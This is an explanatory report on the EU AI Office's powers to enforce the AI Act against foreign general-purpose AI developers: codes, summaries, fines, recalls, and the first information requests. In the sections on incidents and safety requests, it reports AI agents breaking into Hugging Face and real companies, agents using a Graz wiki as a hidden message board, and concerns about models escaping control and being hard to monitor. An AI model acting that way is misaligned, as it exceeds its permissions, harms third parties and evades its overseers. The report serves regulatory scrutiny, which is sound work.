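The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. They can also join a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which Article 53 reserves for companies that follow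 a harmonised European standard.

A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for all three chapters. The Code is likely to influence that assessment. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the AI Office's letters of August 2026 that it expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, has seen how the Office deals with them.

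So the Code's voluntary status is not evidence against the claim that the Act binds foreign developers. The American signatures don't prove the claim either, since a company might sign a voluntary code to please a regulator whose authority it privately doubts. A duty that applies to signatories and non-signatories alike is better evidence.

### The training-data summaries

All providers must use the template for the public summary, and anyone can check whether a company has published its summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three companies had signed the Code and then released new models without a proper summary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information. That month, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI,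 Google and xAI had published no summaries.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). In early August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not state which version. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Some withheld the names of their crawlers, which site owners need in order to block them.

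By 2 December 2026, the tracker AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had 80 summaries. The grades below are AIAL's own judgement, not the AI Office's.

| Provider | Code of Practice | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias (France) | Signed | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Google | Signed | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Signed | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
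| xAI | Safety chapter only | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Tencent | Not signed | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| ByteDance | Not signed | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Meta received the same grades as Anthropic, and Tencent the same as Google, so signing the Code seems to make little difference to the quality of a summary. The summaries from companies that refused to sign are some of the best evidence for the officials' claim that the Act binds foreign developers. Meta rejected the Code but filled in the Act's mandatory form, which suggests it thinks the Act applies to its models. The Chinese companies' summaries suggest the same, even if they fall short of what the law requires.

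In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary that AIAL could find. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. She did not name the developers, so it isn't clear whether the letters prompted the Chinese summaries.

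AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes should have a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, and all 46 come from companies that signed the Code. This does not mean that signatories disclose less than others, because Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi appear in neither AIAL's list of published summaries nor its list of missing ones. All five have released models recently, according to AIAL's August report.

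## How the AI Office can act against a company abroad

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Researchers can assess a developer's training-data summary, but only the Commission can act if it is inadequate. A developer in California or Hangzhou therefore deals with one regulator in Brussels rather than 27 national ones.

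The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Older models have a grace period until 2 August 2027, which generally covers all the duties and not just the training-data summaries, as WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains. The grace period helps frontier developers little, because their leading models are all newer.

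### From a letter to a fine

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office said in an FAQ that its preferred initial tool is informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it expects to continue alongside its formal powers.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Being based abroad makes little difference at this stage, because the request is only a letter and the company's representative in the EU can answer it.

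If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for not answering, according to Euractiv. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so a company that meets all its other duties could still be fined for not answering.

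Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Office. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

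Evaluators in Brussels can test a model that runs on servers in Oregon, but only if the company gives them access. The article does not let the Commission seize a copy of the model, so if the company still refuses, the Commission must resort to a fine.

When the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to require the provider to meet its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one. It can also require the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is also meant to get back what customers already have. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

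Before going that far, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Article 101 sets the ceiling for fines:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while one with €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a fine can be large compared with what a company earns in Europe. If the €10 billion company made only €500 million of its sales there, the maximum fine would equal 60%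 of a year's European revenue.

These are maximum fines, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the amount. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement begins, reshaping startup compliance landscape* explains that penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover for practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Failing to assess a model's systemic risks is not one of those practices, so the 7% ceiling that some reports give, and that Tudorache cited in 2023, does not apply to it.

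### What the July 2026 amendment added

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly strengthened the AI Office's authority over AI systems rather than models. The Office could already supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. Its exclusive authority now also covers cases where one company in a group develops the model and another uses it to build a system, such as a chatbot. It also covers AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise some systems, especially in sectors that have their own regulators.

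The Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The amendment's recitals mention on-site inspections, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalties, which build up until the company complies. A foreign developer with its own chatbot therefore faces two sets of powers, one for the model and one for the chatbot.

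Commission officials can inspect a developer's office in Dublin, but they have no authority to enter its headquarters in San Francisco.

### If the company refuses to pay

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes Commission decisions that order companies to pay money enforceable throughout the EU, but not in places such as California or Beijing. A national authority checks only that the document is genuine, and the Commission can then have assets seized under local civil procedure. If a developer ignores a fine and has no office, bank account or other property in the EU, the Commission has nothing to seize this way.

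American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' taxes and penalties. Most states have statutes on recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not help either, since it covers only civil and commercial matters.

Data protection authorities faced this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs it found online. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

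The authorised representative is of little use for collecting a fine. Its duties concern documents and cooperation, and Article 101 allows fines on providers but does not mention representatives.

A fine is easier to collect if the company has a European subsidiary. The Commission could enforce it against whatever the fined parent owns in the EU, including its shares in the subsidiary and any money that the subsidiary or European customers owe it. The subsidiary's own property is harder to reach, because the subsidiary is a separate company. In competition cases, the Commission often avoids this problem by treating parent and subsidiary as a single undertaking and holding both liable. The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body, not as an undertaking, so it isn't clear that the same approach would work under the Act.

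Whether the AI Office can act against a company abroad matters little in practice for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which have offices and many paying customers in Europe. It matters more for a small foreign lab that sells access online, or for a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights and has no business in Europe.

Barring the model is a stronger threat than a fine because the Commission does not have to collect anything. The company loses its European sales until it complies. Its European business customers also have reason to leave before the model is barred, since few would build a product on a model that may become unlawful to supply.

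A developer abroad could still refuse to withdraw its model and keep serving Europeans over the internet. The July amendment may help the Commission here, because it gives the AI Office the general powers in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation for the systems it supervises. Under that regulation, authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to a website when they have no other way to remove a serious risk. The Office could plausibly use this power against a foreign chatbot, though it has not tried.

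Neither measure has much effect on open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot get the copies back, so a withdrawal mainly stops new downloads from official pages. Exclusion also does not deter a company that earns almost nothing in Europe. The Commission's power to enforce here depends on companies wanting access to the European market, as did Breton's prediction that nobody would leave.

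### The first requests

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". Virkkunen told Euractiv about them in an interview published on 26 August. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). These dates are compatible if Virkkunen spoke before her press service did.

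The recipients of the letters are harder to establish. More than 30 companies received the questions on copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some but not all developers of the most advanced models had received requests on safety, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Cornelißen cites an Agence Europe report that the letters went mainly to companies outside these informal talks. As of mid-September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.

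On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin. Five days later Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. According to Stanciuc, the requests to the two companies date from October, so they may have been separate from the August letters.

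The safety requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Under security, the Office asks whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen had told Euractiv in August that the Commission also wanted to know how companies would prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission was interested in how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with outside safety recommendations.

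On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was describing what Article 93 allows, and he did not say the Commission was preparing to use it.

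On the day Virkkunen addressed the Scientific Panel, it held a special meeting on models that escape control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", but she did not name any company.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That month, three civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the "full escalation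 ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines.

By early December both companies had answered, which is evidence that American developers accept the Commission's authority at least as far as Article 91. Answering a letter, however, is the easiest of the Act's demands to meet. The Commission had not yet opened the formal investigations that Bloomberg expected, or announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

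### Staff and expertise

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect. They supervise some of the world's richest companies, which compete with the unit for the same specialists. In the spring, AI Office officials told Politico that the office was understaffed and lacked the standing within the EU to handle a major crisis. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi) reports that the German MEP Axel Voss, worried about the office's "lack of capacities", asked it not to spend energy on "niche concerns".

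The Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office on 31 July, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. It also appointed 60 experts to the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and plans to use specialised AI safety firms. Recital 29 of the July amendment calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but leaves the decision to the EU's budget procedure. Outside experts can test a model but cannot take over the legal work of building a case that survives in court.

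### Access to Mythos

The Commission's difficulties with Anthropic in spring 2026 showed how little it could do without formal powers. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected technology and security companies. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested it directly. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cybersecurity model without being pressed.

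Regnier answered that once the powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told MEPs that from August Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU.

Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, two months before anyone could compel it to. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The approaching deadline may have helped persuade Anthropic, though OpenAI's offer also put pressure on the company.

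The new powers do not fully solve the problem, because they cover only models within the Act's scope. Article 92 may not cover a dangerous model that its developer gives only to partners outside the EU, even though the Commission would want to test such a model before it reached the EU.

### Learning of incidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

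*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If that is true, Benifei was wrong about what the Commission knew, though Parliament and the public may well have relied on the blog.

His wider concern is harder to dismiss, because the Office depends heavily on companies to report on themselves. OpenAI filed no report on the separate incident in May. It did report that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay". The Commission has since opened channels through which whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on GPAI models could give it information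 that developers leave out.

### Pressure from Washington

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bertuzzi describes a Mythos-based model that Anthropic withdrew under US export controls because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. For European customers, the US government had in practice done what Article 93 allows the EU to do, before the EU had.

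The Commission might also demand access to a model under Article 92 when American export controls forbid the developer to give it. The AI Act cannot override an American export ban, and a fine for obeying one would be hard to defend as proportionate. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, so the June restrictions did not permanently prevent official testing, but the EU still depends on American permission. According to Uuk, Virkkunen is seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, on the grounds that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur.

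The EU also faces economic pressure. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. McNamara told Bertuzzi the danger was that Washington would also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A tariff would fall on European exporters who have nothing to do with AI, so fining a developer could cost Europe far more than the amount of the fine.

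The Google fine is the best evidence that the Commission will act despite such threats. By McNamara's account, the Trump administration had already objected in December 2025, when the Commission was applying the same law, and the Commission still went ahead. It may be more cautious with the AI Act, which is newer and has weaker precedents. Article 93 also allows a less confrontational course, in which the Commission accepts a developer's commitments, makes them binding and closes the case without a fine.
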